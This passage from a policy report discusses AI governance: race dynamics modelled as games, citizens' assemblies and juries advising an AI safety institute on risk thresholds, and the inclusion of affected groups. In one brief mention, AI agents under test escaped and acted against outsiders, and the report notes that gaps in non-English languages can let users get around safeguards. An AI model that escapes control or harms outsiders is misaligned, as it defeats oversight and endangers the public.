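Both races, they argue, resemble Jean-Jacques Rousseau's parable of the stag hunt. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but each can leave at any moment to catch a hare, which is a poor but certain meal. Nobody prefers the hare, and a hunter goes after it only because he suspects that somebody else is about to. In the same way, a company might prefer that everyone pace (develop AI slowly enough to make it safe) and still race because it doesn't trust the others.

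The table illustrates how much trust this takes, using invented numbers. It gives one company's payoffs, and its rival faces the same choice.

| | The rival paces | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The company paces | 4 | 0 |
| The company races | 3 | 2 |

If the chance that the rival paces is *p*, pacing is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Pacing is better only when 4*p* is more than 2 + *p*, which means *p* has to be above two thirds. If the company thinks there is a 60% chance that its rival will pace, pacing is worth 2.4 and racing 2.6, so it races. Its rival reasons the same way, and both end up with 2 when they could have had 4.

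Cooperation gets harder with more companies. Suppose a company has five rivals, a single defector is enough to make cooperation fail, and each rival independently has a 90% chance of keeping its word. The chance that all five do is only 59%, which is too low. So the agreement of three famous chief executives is encouraging, but it achieves little if a fourth is still racing.

The argument also assumes that racing alone pays 3. If it paid 5, a company would do better by racing whatever its rival did. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and trust can't solve it. Landemore and Tang think the payoff is lower than 5 because a temporary lead might ruin everyone, including the leader. People who share Hinton's fears will agree. But a president who thinks the danger is exaggerated, or that the first country to build superhuman AI will dominate the rest, may well put the figure at 5. He would then race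 even if he were certain that China would stop.

### Could an assembly make the rivals trust each other?

If the race really is a stag hunt, the competitors can escape it if each is assured that the others will hold back too. Landemore and Tang say this requires verification and a witness whom all sides believe. The evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit would provide some verification. But the companies engage these evaluators and set the thresholds for their judgments, so rival companies have limited reason to trust them, and rival governments have less. To remedy this, Landemore and Tang propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both the AI companies and national governments.

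Verification helps even when it fails to prevent cheating. If inspectors catch a racing rival early, the company that kept its word can start racing again before it falls too far behind. If that company then gets 1 instead of 0, pacing is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*), and the trust it requires falls from two thirds to a half.

An assembly of a hundred people chosen by lottery has no means of finding a secret data centre, and would know about one only if inspectors told it. If the inspectors are good, the rival can read their report for itself, and if they aren't, the assembly will be misled along with everyone else.

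An assembly might be more useful for deciding what counts as pacing. At present each company chooses its own threshold, so companies have no common limit to keep to. In a Japanese television interview (SayIt, *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary*, 2026), Tang compared AI tools to means of transport ranging from bicycles to rockets. She said that translation and other tools known to be safe should keep accelerating, and should get the computing power that would otherwise go to the least understood systems. That draws a rough line, but somebody still has to decide which systems fall on each side. A company whose product fell on the wrong side would find it harder to accuse a randomly chosen assembly of bias than a committee its competitors had helped to pick.

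The assembly could also make racing less attractive to a president, even if he trusted China no more than before. If a representative group of Americans heard the evidence and concluded by a large majority that racing was reckless, a president who kept racing might lose votes. Similar pressure would probably be much weaker in China, where the leadership doesn't face competitive elections.

It's hard to imagine the US or Chinese government accepting a global assembly as its witness. If members were drawn in proportion to population, about 17 in every 100 would be Chinese and four would be American. Yet the US has roughly 75% of the world's AI computing capacity and China has 15%, according to The Korea Times. Washington would be putting its most valuable industry before a body with few American members, and it might also doubt that the Chinese members could speak freely. Beijing might distrust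 an assembly designed largely by Western academics and charities.

The US and Chinese governments have a mixed record since the September calls. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the US rejected any centralised international control of AI. A few days later President Trump announced a voluntary accord under which companies promised internal monitoring, outside auditors and independent board oversight. The US and China did agree on a way to inform each other of AI incidents and planned further talks for November, according to The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on*. Twenty countries and the European Union called for AI to stay under human control, possibly with a global oversight body, but neither the US nor China signed.

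The incident channel gives the two countries that matter most modest assurance about each other, and they arranged it without involving citizens. No government has said that a citizens' assembly's word would change its estimate of what a rival will do, and nobody has tested the idea. For now, an assembly alone would probably raise a government's confidence in its rival only slightly. It might add something useful if inspectors had a right of access in both countries, though most of the reassurance would come from the inspectors.

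### What could make a decision stick

Landemore doesn't claim her global constitution would be enforceable. She compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court enforces but governments and charities have invoked for decades. States that ignored the constitution would damage their reputations, and might be shut out of joint safety research or favourable deals on chips. She admits that "none of that is a guarantee" and that many signatories of the Declaration violate it daily. The threat of exclusion from chip deals is also weak against the country that has three quarters of the computing power.

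Other supporters of citizens' assemblies share this doubt. DemocracyNext, a non-profit that promotes them and that Landemore has advised, argued for local and regional deliberation on AI shortly before the Paris AI summit of February 2025. It objected that no global authority has the power to carry out what a global assembly decides. A city council can refuse to buy an AI system that its residents have rejected, although it has little influence over how quickly OpenAI trains its next model.

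National governments could do more, which makes Pull the Plug's demand for a binding assembly worth considering. In a stag hunt, a country can gain by binding itself, even if others remain free to race ahead. Suppose American law bound the US to pace, and China could see that the US was keeping to the law. With the payoffs above, China would get 4 for pacing and 3 for racing, so it would pace. If the payoff for racing alone is 5, however, China would race and the US would get 0. A binding assembly is therefore a good bet if Landemore and Tang have described the race correctly, but a disastrous one if they haven't.

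A limit on AI would also have to last. A new Congress can repeal an old one's law, and China would know this. Changing the constitution by referendum, as Ireland did, is one way to make a citizens' decision harder to reverse. Ireland's assemblies on marriage equality and abortion led to successful referendums and constitutional changes, as Landemore and colleagues note. The assemblies had no binding power, so the final decision fell to voters, after a group of people much like them had spent months on the question.

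## The case for a limited role: citizens judge values, experts test systems

Ireland's citizens' assemblies on marriage and abortion considered mostly moral questions and left medical practice to doctors. A more modest proposal for AI would divide the work in the same way. Citizens would say what society values and how much risk it should accept, specialists would test systems and handle emergencies, and citizens would later judge whether institutions had behaved properly. This would be a much easier task for a jury than setting the pace of a whole industry, and a government could try it without a treaty or a new law.

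### Which tasks suit citizens

Handling an incident like the one at AISI this year, when agents under test acted against outsiders, involves at least four jobs. A citizens' jury would be good at some of them and very bad at others.

Long before the test, somebody has to decide how much risk to outsiders is worth taking to find out what such agents can do. Citizens are well suited to this decision because it depends more on values than on technical skill. It also isn't urgent, so a jury can work slowly without doing much harm, and its members have time to change their minds.

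Once AI agents have escaped, investigators may have only hours to diagnose what went wrong, while organisers need weeks to invite and seat a jury. Four days of briefings can't teach jurors to read an agent's logs. The logs might also contain a working method of attack, and each extra person who sees it could leak it. These limits would also apply to highly intelligent people trained in other fields, such as heart surgeons.

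It is harder to decide who should choose an emergency response. Someone has to act at once, but officials might abuse their power over other people. A citizens' jury can't meet in time to make the decision, but it can set limits on officials in advance. For example, it might let officials ask a company to suspend a model for three days on their own judgement, but require them to then go to a minister and publish their reasons. Such limits would probably be more useful than a script for particular events, because the worst emergencies are often ones that nobody imagined.

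Afterwards, somebody should review whether the institution acted legitimately, and citizens can help again here. Whether AISI warned the victims soon enough is a question of fairness, and jurors can compare what officials did with the standards an earlier jury set. Officials who expect such a review also have more reason to follow those standards. However, the jurors would depend on specialists' written account of events, perhaps with secret parts missing. Hindsight also makes it easy to condemn a decision that was reasonable at the time.

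The AI & Democracy Foundation, which promotes public deliberation on AI, makes a similar distinction in its *Frequently asked questions*. It thinks deliberation suits questions such as how to distribute benefits and burdens, but is less suited to predicting what would happen if a government took a particular step.

### How much power to hand over

People who accept this division of labour can still disagree about how much power citizens should have over their share. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) offers a six-level scale for this, the Democracy Levels framework. Each level shows how much of a decision has passed from an existing authority, such as a ministry or a company, to a democratic process. The framework is modelled on the scale engineers use for self-driving cars, in which control passes in stages from the driver to the car.

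| Level | What the democratic process does | What the existing authority keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | The whole decision |
| 1 | Makes recommendations | The choice of when to ask, what to ask and what to do with the answer |
| 2 | Writes a complete decision, which takes effect by default | A power to amend or veto it, under a procedure or criteria fixed beforehand |
| 3 | Makes a binding decision | The choice of when to ask and what to ask |
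| 4 | Makes binding decisions whenever a set condition arises | The design of the system, including the conditions that trigger it |
| 5 | Also decides when and how such processes run | Nothing within that area of decisions |

The framework's example is rules on how AI systems may try to persuade people. At level 1, an assembly sends the ministry recommendations, and the ministry is free to write any rules it chooses. At level 2, the assembly writes the rules itself, and they come into force unless the ministry vetoes them on grounds it named in advance. This is a bigger change than it looks, because if the ministry does nothing, the assembly's rules take effect, whereas at level 1 its recommendations would be ignored.

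An authority can be at different levels for different decisions. Meta's Oversight Board, a body that reviews the company's moderation of posts, is at level 4 for individual posts and level 1 for broader policy. But the board's members aren't a representative sample of any population, so a high level shows that power has moved, but not necessarily to the public. Ovadya and colleagues warn that moving up the levels with a poor process can bind an authority to a poor decision. They therefore assess separately how good the process is, whether the authority can commit itself, and whether the public trusts the arrangement.

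They also describe an imaginary assembly that advises the UK government on the risks of AI persuasion. A lottery selects 100 people to match the population on age, gender, region, education and home ownership. The members meet for six full days and four evenings, 60 hours in all, and hear from experts, interested groups and the government before agreeing on recommendations. The government promises to reply publicly, to present the recommendations to Parliament and, as far as it can, to carry out those it accepts in principle. An independent body reports on the government's progress.

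This elaborate assembly would still be only at level 1, because the government could reject anything it recommended. Ovadya and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that the organisers set the initial agenda and that officials would have to interpret the recommendations, which aren't detailed enough to implement directly. They describe facilitators who kept the recommendations concrete and a public eager to take part, but both the assembly and these successes are hypothetical.

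Most versions of the limited role are at level 1 too. AISI could go to level 2 on matters within its own control, for instance by adopting a jury's rule on publishing test results unless the rule broke the law or endangered security. It couldn't do this for model releases, which it doesn't decide. In an emergency, the framework's checklist for choosing a level points to a lower level.

A regular review of AISI's conduct would start automatically, as at level 4, but end in advice, as at level 1, so it doesn't fit any level neatly. The automatic start might matter more than a binding verdict, because an institution that can choose when it is reviewed will be tempted to skip the years when something went wrong.

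### What a jury could do for AISI

AISI decides a good deal about its own work, and the table shows five tasks that it could give a jury.

| Task | A question for the jury | What AISI could do with the answer | What AISI couldn't do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research priorities | Which dangers deserve more of AISI's time next year? | Move staff and grants | Overrule ministers' priorities |
| Harms to test | What might this system do to people that the present tests would miss? | Design a new test and ask companies for access | Force a company to hand over a model |
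| Risk thresholds | How likely must a disaster be before AISI raises the alarm? | Warn ministers and the developer at that point | Stop the release |
| Publication | When is AISI justified in keeping a result secret? | Adopt a rule and explain each exception | Publish official secrets |
| Yearly review | Did AISI keep its promises and treat people fairly? | Reply in writing and change its procedures | Punish a company that ignored its warnings |

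Research priorities are the easiest place to begin, because AISI could act on a jury's advice almost at once. A jury could say whether research on emotional dependence on chatbots deserves as much funding as research on fraud, but it shouldn't choose between two experimental designs.

Citizens may notice harms worth testing for that specialists miss. *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026), a study of public opinion, found concerns that a standard risk assessment might overlook. The EU's AI Act classes judges' use of AI as high-risk, which allows it under conditions. Some respondents thought it should be classed as unacceptable, because a machine has no empathy and can't grasp the circumstances of a case. AISI could test part of this objection, for example by checking whether a model misses facts about a defendant that a judge would think important. AISI couldn't test whether a defendant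 is entitled to a human judge, and would have to pass that objection on to ministers.

AI developers mostly define their thresholds by what a model can do, without stating how much harm they are willing to accept. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, recommend first deciding what probability of a given amount of harm is acceptable. Modellers then trace how a model's abilities could lead to that harm and estimate the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit. That level becomes a capability threshold, and evaluators test for it. A jury could help decide what risk is acceptable and would leave the modelling and testing to specialists.

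AI companies don't seem to have asked the public much about how much risk is acceptable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's framework 0% for consultation because it found no evidence that the developer had asked people what level of risk they would accept. Governments at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul set out to identify thresholds for severe risk, but according to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), nobody has published a single authoritative set. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that in American aviation the regulator, not the companies, decides how often catastrophic accidents are acceptable. AISI advises government and isn't that kind of regulator, so a jury could only advise it on a threshold. That threshold could still embarrass a minister who had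 received a warning from AISI and done nothing.

A jury might propose that AISI publish every result within 90 days unless the result would give an attacker practical help. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and Kryś (2026) call for tiered disclosure, in which some readers see more than others. Security specialists would have to judge what helps an attacker, but citizens could decide how strong a reason AISI needs to withhold a result from them.

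### Two risks with the same expected deaths

An invented example shows what a jury could add to a threshold. Suppose AISI is worried about two risks. One is a virus that someone engineers with an AI system's help, which has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in any year and would kill 1,000 people. The other is an AI-assisted attack that shuts down a hospital's computers, which has a 1 in 10 chance each year and would kill 10 people.

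To get the expected deaths per year, multiply the chance by the number of people killed:

- rare disaster: 1/1,000 × 1,000 = 1
- frequent accident: 1/10 × 10 = 1

The averages are identical, but living with each risk is very different. Over ten years, the chance of at least one hospital attack of this kind is about 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and the chance of the virus is about 1% (1 − 0.999¹⁰). Testing can help estimate these figures, but it cannot determine which risk is more acceptable.

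Both sides have decent arguments. A thousand deaths at once might overwhelm hospitals and leave a whole town in mourning, which is worse than the same number spread over a century. But the hospital deaths will almost certainly happen, and it seems callous to allow them in order to guard against a disaster that nobody now alive may ever see.

Regulators disagree about this too. Koessler and colleagues report that regulators accept a yearly chance of an accident killing 1,000 people that ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the country and industry. The limits probably differ partly because they cover different things, since a limit for a single tunnel should be stricter than one for a whole industry. But some regulators deliberately treat large accidents as worse than their expected deaths imply.

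The Dutch nuclear rule does this openly. For an accident that kills 10 × *N* people, it allows a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000, divided by *N*². For 10 deaths *N* is 1, so the limit is 1 in 100,000, and the frequent accident is 10,000 times over it. For 1,000 deaths *N* is 100, so the limit is 1 in a billion, and the rare disaster is a million times over it. The rule therefore treats the rare disaster as 100 times less acceptable than the frequent accident. If it divided by *N* instead of *N*², both risks would be 10,000 times over their limits. The choice of exponent is a moral judgement about how much extra weight to give large accidents, and a jury could usefully discuss it.

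AISI could ask its jury: "We can work on only one of these risks next year. Which should it be, and how much worse would the other have to become before you changed your mind?" This is better than asking whether the risks are acceptable, because AISI can reassign its staff but can't forbid anyone from taking either risk.

The jurors would need a few pages of evidence:

- the chance and the death toll for each risk, as ranges, with an account of who disagrees and why
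- the chances over ten years as well as one, since "1 in 10 a year" and "probably within the decade" can leave different impressions
- who would be likely to die, and what other harm each event would do
- what AISI's work could realistically achieve against each risk
- the benefits that people would lose if companies restricted the AI systems involved

The ranges might be very wide. Jackson and colleagues say that the field still lacks rigorous quantitative methods, so an honest briefing might put the chance of the virus disaster anywhere between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 a year. Waiting wouldn't settle which figure is right, because even if the true chance were 1 in 100, there would be an 82% chance of no such disaster in the next twenty years. An equally large error in the estimate for the hospital attack would show up much sooner. The jurors should also discuss how cautious to be about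 a figure that nobody can check, because that is another value judgement.

A verdict that AISI should "take all risks seriously and put people first" would be useless, because AISI could claim to be following it whatever it did. A usable verdict might read:

> We voted 17 to 7 for AISI to work on the rare disaster first, because a country recovers more easily from many small losses than from one enormous one. AISI should switch to the frequent accident if its expected deaths become more than five times those of the rare disaster. Five was the middle answer when each of us privately wrote down a number. The seven who disagreed would protect hospitals first because deaths there are nearly certain. AISI should ask a jury again if either estimate changes more than tenfold.

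AISI can apply the jury's ratio without guessing what the jurors meant. If new tests raise the estimated chance of the hospital attack to 3 in 10, its expected toll is three times that of the virus, and AISI carries on as before. If better safeguards cut the chance of the virus to 1 in 10,000, the hospital attack's expected toll is ten times that of the virus, and AISI switches. The specialists keep updating the figures and use the ratio to decide what to do.

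### Where values and testing overlap

The example looks simple partly because it counts only deaths. Whoever chose that measure before the jury met left out discrimination, lost privacy and damage to public trust. Ziosi and colleagues observe that organisations already decide which impacts to emphasise and how to measure success at the planning stage of risk management. They add that capability thresholds are poorly suited to harms that a model's performance doesn't reveal, such as breaches of fundamental rights.

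Even the choice of a baseline involves values as well as statistics. Many developers ask how much risk a new model adds, but they use different baselines, including their own last model and their competitors' models. Suppose each new model is 10% riskier than the one before, and everyone agrees that 10% is a small increase. After ten models the risk is 2.6 times what it was at the start, although nobody approved an increase of that size. A model can therefore seem safe when compared with its predecessor but unsafe when compared with a world before such models.

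The same problem arises in choosing between tests. One evaluation might take a day and miss a tenth of dangerous behaviour, while another takes a month and misses a twentieth. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (*Science*, 2026) concludes that where the evidence is incomplete, deciding whether such differences matter requires a normative judgement.

Supporters of the limited role mostly accept this. The foundation's *Frequently asked questions* concedes that it's impossible to separate normative and technical decisions completely, and Ovadya and colleagues describe many apparently technical choices, including what data to collect, as value-laden. The practical remedy is to involve citizens earlier. A jury could discuss which harms to count and which baseline to use before specialists design the tests, and the specialists could consult it again when a choice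 of method turned out to depend on values. The specialists would have to recognise such choices, which isn't easy for people who make them every day.

A more worrying problem is that specialists also write the jurors' briefing. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), an audience at Harvard estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe if advanced AI developed unimpeded. After one talk and a two-sided conversation, the median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, and people who had known least beforehand moved most. People who attend a talk on AI risk aren't a random sample, and an evening with one main speaker differs greatly from a jury with rival witnesses. The rise might have been a sensible response to good arguments, but a persuasive speaker who was wrong could have produced the same rise, especially among people who know little about the subject, as most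 jurors do at the start.

If AISI's scientists privately wanted more money for work on viruses, they could sway the jury in the example without lying. They could open with the 1,000 deaths, leave the ten-year figures to an appendix and invite a virologist who tells good stories. An oversight group whose members disagree would catch some of this. Organisers could also have critics of AISI write a rival briefing, give different tables of jurors the same facts in different orders to see whether their answers differ, and let the jurors reject the question. Health juries provide some evidence that lay people can weigh technical trade-offs, but jurors can weigh only the trade-offs they are shown.

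### Combining juries with other kinds of involvement

A single jury also disbands after giving its verdict, so it can't check what specialists do with that verdict or notice if the next year's briefing changes. In *Public governance of medical artificial intelligence research in the UK*, McKay, Williams and colleagues (2022) propose a solution for research that trains AI on patients' data, which is to connect three existing kinds of public involvement that currently have little communication between them.

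Citizens' juries and similar forums represent the population well but have little time to learn and no formal link to decisions. Patient and public involvement groups, in which patients and other lay people advise researchers, often for years, learn more and get to know the decision-makers. But their members are disproportionately white, older, middle-class and well educated. Data access committees decide which researchers may use a database, so their lay members have real power, but each committee often has only one or two.

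Under the proposal, a forum would discuss how researchers should use medical data and examine the results of past decisions. The patient group would turn the forum's conclusions into practical advice, and the lay members of the data access committee would argue for that advice at its meetings. If the committee was unsure about a request, it could ask for a public discussion, which the patient group would help design. The committee would have the final say, but both it and the patient group would have to give reasons whenever they departed from the forum's view. Forum members would serve longer than jurors normally do, much like members of a standing lay council, so that they could learn from the results of decisions.

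For AISI, this might mean a jury on values, a smaller group that stays on to work out what the verdict means for particular tests, and a few lay seats on the advisory board. The lay members could object when a question of values was presented as a question of method. This addresses the weakest point of the limited role, which is that specialists otherwise decide alone which questions are theirs to decide.

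One weakness of this chain is that the recommendations of the jury, the most representative body, reach the board only through a smaller group that tends to be older and better educated than the public. If the jury wanted more work on fraud against benefit claimants and the smaller group found the idea impractical, the board might receive only a weakened version of the request. The duty to give reasons would help, provided that someone from the original jury was still involved to read them. The comparison with medicine also overstates the power that lay members would have at AISI. Lay members of a data access committee share its power to refuse researchers data, whereas lay members of AISI's board would only help give advice. McKay and colleagues describe their model as an invitation to researchers, and they haven't tested it.

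## The case for involving affected groups and civil society

Patient groups like those in the medical proposal let researchers hear from people who have to live with the results of a technology. Some academics and campaigners would start with such people instead of adding them to a jury's work later. They want to prioritise the groups that AI is most likely to harm, and civil society, meaning the charities, unions and campaign groups that speak for them. Anna Colom of the Ada Lovelace Institute said in UKAuthority's *Review conveys that public is neutral on AI* that decisions about AI cannot be legitimate without the views and experience of the people it affects most.

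### What a lottery misses

Suppose 2% of the population claims a disability benefit, and officials use an AI system to help decide who gets it. A jury of 25 people chosen by lottery would include 0.5 claimants on average. It would have about a 60% chance (0.98²⁵) of including none, and only a 9% chance of including at least two, who could back each other up. Even an assembly of 150 would have a 5% chance of including none. If claimants were half as likely as other people to answer the invitation, perhaps because many were ill, the chance of a 25-person jury without any would rise to 78%. Quotas for age, sex and region would do little to change this.

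Suppose the system's mistakes harm 1 in 10 claimants and, through mix-ups over identity, 1 in 1,000 other people. Claimants then make up about two thirds of those harmed, but they get only 2% of the seats on a perfectly representative jury. Supporters of lotteries think this is fair because every citizen has the same chance of a seat. Supporters of involving affected groups think seats should be allocated by harm rather than by population.

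The other jurors may well care about claimants, but they can't weigh a problem nobody has told them about. In the Edinburgh Futures Institute's *A shrinking path to safety*, Shannon Vallor and Ewa Luger recall that engineers designed seat belts and crash-test dummies for the average male body, and that women died in crashes at much higher rates. During the Covid pandemic, pulse oximeters, which measure oxygen in the blood, often missed dangerously low levels in darker-skinned patients. In 2023, when the UK government was hiring technical experts to work on AI safety, Vallor and Luger asked who would decide which systems were "low risk", and low risk to whom.

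These examples are better evidence for testing products on a wide range of people than for reserving seats for any group. Women are half the population, so a lottery would have put about 12 on a jury of 25, and those women probably wouldn't have known about the dummies.

A stronger argument is that campaign groups outlast juries. After a jury has disbanded, a campaign group can still read the minister's reply, notice a year later that nothing has happened, and take legal action. The European AI & Society Fund's *15 new grantees to hold governments, employers and tech companies accountable* includes €200,000 for Intérêt à Agir, a French collective of legal experts who help civil society bring court cases over fundamental rights.

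### What the American listening session recommended

The academics and campaigners who met the US institute at Princeton in September 2024 accepted that security risks could have far-reaching consequences. But they also wanted the institute to work on harms from AI already in use, such as bias in language models and failures in systems that run the water supply. They thought some of these harms could become greater risks if nobody dealt with them. By contrast, British ministers removed bias from their own institute's remit five months later.

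The participants also suggested a public system for reporting harm. The US institute would supply standard templates, and the reports would go into a shared database for independent analysts to study. Suppose a housing charity finds that a landlord's AI system keeps rejecting tenants who use a translation app. One report would be weak evidence, but if six charities in different cities filed the same complaint, testers would have a good reason to build an evaluation around it. According to the Institute for Advanced Study, which hosted the session, governments might offer civil society groups incentives to respond.

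A database of this kind would count reports rather than harms, so a group with a well-staffed charity would appear to suffer more than a group without one. It would also be of little use for the rarest dangers, such as an engineered epidemic, because nobody can report them before they first happen. An institute could still learn a lot from it about everyday harms, which laboratory tests are likely to miss.

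Participants also wanted outside groups to receive information in return, and asked for methods that would show how developers had used the test results. If an institute publishes only a model's score, the public can't tell how the model achieved it or whether the developer fixed anything before releasing the next version. Sharing more might be difficult for an institute that relies on companies' consent to test their models, since a company could make confidentiality a condition of access.

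Academics at one meeting recommended employing experts from more academic disciplines, and they had a good reason. One participant said that safety isn't a property of a model, because it depends on how the model interacts with people and its surroundings. Testers would therefore need help from social scientists to study the places where people use a model as well as the model itself. Language experts could also find security flaws that a team testing only in English would miss, because a model's misunderstandings in some languages might let users get around its safeguards.

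Some participants objected to asking charities to list harms at all. They wanted governments to examine how AI and talk about AI safety change who has power over whom. This is a reasonable subject for research, but it's much harder to turn into a test that an institute could run.

### Countries outside the network

Campaigners often use "global majority" to mean the people of Africa, Asia, Latin America and other regions outside the rich West, who make up most of humanity. The international network of AI safety institutes gave them little representation at first. Its ten founding members included only one African country, Kenya, and no Latin American countries.

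The Princeton participants noted that most countries have no large AI developer, and that some have no AI expertise either but still suffer social or environmental harm from the technology. They argued that such countries shouldn't be excluded from safety research, and that richer ones may need to share training, data and computing infrastructure. They also doubted that countries with very different approaches could agree on risk thresholds, and a country without trained testers can't argue about where to set them.

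*To Ensure a Responsible AI Future, We Need Global Cooperation* (2024), from the American think tank New America, proposed dialogues with civil society in the US, the Global South, Asia and the EU alongside the network's technical meetings. It drew loosely on the Pugwash conferences on nuclear risk. The first of these, in 1957, brought together 22 eminent scientists from ten countries. Pugwash is a strange model for widening participation, since it shows only that experts can talk across borders. Digital Empowerment Foundation's *PAIRS Preview* describes a discussion, with perspectives from India, Chile, Brazil and Nigeria, that was closer to ordinary people's lives. Its participants wanted methods that "meet people where they are", including through existing local projects that help people get online.

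AI safety institutes can't rely on opinion research alone. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of that research, concentrates on North America and Europe, where it could be more thorough. The University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* later announced a broader collection of more than 80 public participation exercises on AI, held over five years with over 200,000 participants from more than 95 countries.

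### Who is missing from the evidence

Public Voices in AI was a British research project that ran from April 2024 to March 2025. Its *How to build the AI-enabled society* argues that there is no single public, and that people with money and connections find it easier to influence AI. It concludes that public participation should centre on the people who are most affected and least represented.

Susan Oman and Sara Cannizzaro reviewed more than 300 studies for the project, recording who had asked whom about what, and why. Standard reviews exclude research that falls short of some benchmark, such as a representative sample. Oman (2025) objected in *Assuring Inclusive AI* that this often removes small studies made with marginalised people, so the reviewers set out to appraise those too. However, this approach also lets in weak studies.

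Researchers' findings about public opinion tended to match their own views of AI, with enthusiasts finding enthusiasm and critics finding worry. Few studies properly included a diverse population, and some collected details such as respondents' backgrounds but did not use them to compare opinions. Oman and Cannizzaro, in *Re-viewing evidence as call to action*, added that some reports favoured the views of white, male and middle-class people, which made the public seem more comfortable with AI than it was.

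One study found that Black women supported the use of AI in diagnosing breast cancer, but its researchers had approached only Black women and had worded the questions in a way that favoured this finding. Oman calls this "inclusion washing" in *Improving AI is reliant on evidence that includes people's experiences and opinions*. The example shows that decision-makers can badly misread a group that medicine has often failed, and that consulting the group directly does not prevent this when the people asking want a particular answer.

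The project also surveyed AI researchers for *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), emailing almost 100,000 people who had written AI papers and analysing 4,260 responses. Of the respondents, 81% were men and 17% worked in low- and middle-income countries. A large majority worried that AI would harm some members of the public more than others. But when asked for their single biggest worry, only about four of the 3,718 who answered (0.1%) mentioned a lack of public involvement.

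The question allowed only one worry, so the other respondents may still have cared about participation. More tellingly, the first report on the survey, UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), found that researchers wanted the public involved "downstream, not upstream", which roughly means in how society uses AI but not in what researchers build. About three quarters of respondents worked in universities or research organisations, so the survey is a poor guide to opinion inside the leading AI companies.

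The Public Voices team reached less well-represented people through local researchers who already knew their communities. In *Making good* (O'Keeffe, 2025), 47 people from Belfast, Brixton and Southampton said they wanted AI to benefit everyone and protect the most vulnerable, and wanted more local control over how it entered their lives. The project also funded work led by community organisations, including the Migrants' Rights Network and The Workers' Observatory.

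Forty-seven people can explain why they distrust a technology, but they can't show how many others do. The project used a representative survey of 3,513 UK residents to measure that, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025). A sample of that size would include about 70 people from a group that makes up 2% of the population. If they were typical of the group, that would be enough to estimate its opinion to within about 12 percentage points, which no jury could do.

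A six-member People's Advisory Panel gave the project some continuity. It met six times between July 2024 and February 2025, according to Connected by Data's *Public Voices in AI*. The panel discussed which communities the proposed research had missed and commented on early government plans for digital services in a session with officials from the department that oversees AISI. The organisers chose members for their geographic and demographic diversity, but only from applicants who had already taken part in public engagement on AI. Members had more time to learn than jurors do, but people who volunteer for public engagement a second time are not very typical of the public.

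### A stakeholder assembly that asked for a lottery

The Edinburgh meeting of 26 March 2026 brought together people from government, the NHS, finance, universities, civic groups and the wider public. In three sessions, they discussed infrastructure, AI adoption and ethics. Experts opened each session, and participants then moved to 13 tables, each with a different prompt. The group at each table wrote three policy actions on cards. Facilitators put the cards on a shared wall, grouped them and marked the duplicates to see where the groups agreed.

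*Governing the Future* (University of Edinburgh, 2026) reports that several tables of participants independently asked for a standing citizens' assembly on AI. The university called this the most significant finding of the day and recommended that the UK government set up such an assembly, with the university itself as "institutional partner". The university worded the recommendations and cautioned that they were not a verbatim record, so readers can't tell whether any table asked for it to be the partner. At least ten of the 13 expert speakers also worked there. The assembly may still be a good idea, but a jury's oversight group is meant to catch this sort of influence.

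The university explained in detail how the discussions worked, but not how it chose the 99 participants, so outsiders can't work out anyone's chance of being invited or whether people who dislike AI were invited. A lottery with published quotas would make both clear. But choosing people by hand lets an organiser make sure that a nurse and a disability campaigner take part, whereas a lottery without quotas for 99 seats has a 14% chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 2% of the population.

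The participants' requests are also in tension. They wanted the assembly to give a lasting voice to the people most affected by AI, including children. But an assembly chosen by lottery would give those people seats only in proportion to their numbers, and organisers usually draw from adults. The government would have to choose between selection by lottery and a lasting voice for the most affected, or find a way to combine them.

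### Who speaks for the people affected

Unlike a juror, who claims to speak only for herself, an organisation claims to represent other people and may not reflect their views. The director of a disability charity might oppose any use of AI in benefit decisions, while some members who have waited nine months for a human assessor would rather risk a decision made by AI.

An open invitation to stakeholders will also tend to favour those who can afford to send somebody to every meeting, including AI companies. The European AI & Society Fund set aside €1.89 million for 18 organisations to support migrants, disabled people and others in debates about AI (*Announcing €2m further grantmaking to support work on AI & Society*). That is an average of €105,000 each, which a large AI company could easily spend on one lobbyist.

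Grants can help civil society groups take part. In the European AI & Society Fund's *€1.8 million to sustain 14 public interest organisations*, the small group Algorithm Audit credits its grant with letting it hire more full-time staff. But a group that depends on grants also has to satisfy its funders. And if an institute invites a poorly funded organisation without paying it, it may be using free labour to create the appearance of consent. This is one of the practices that critics call "participation washing", a term discussed in *Going public* (2023).

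It can also be hard to say who is affected. They are fairly easy to identify when an AI system assesses benefit claims, but an engineered virus would threaten everyone, with older and sicker people probably in more danger. Limits on AI also affect people, such as patients waiting for a drug that a restricted model might have helped to find. The choice of which groups count as affected can influence the verdict almost as much as the wording of the question.

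One reply to these objections is to keep the lottery but reserve seats. NatCen's *People's Vision for R&D* (2024), a public discussion of research and development, set quotas for participants' political leaning and familiarity with the subject. A jury on benefit decisions could likewise reserve 5 of its 25 seats for claimants and fill them by lottery among claimants instead of asking a charity to nominate people. That would avoid the charity director's problem, and no claimant would be the only one on the jury.

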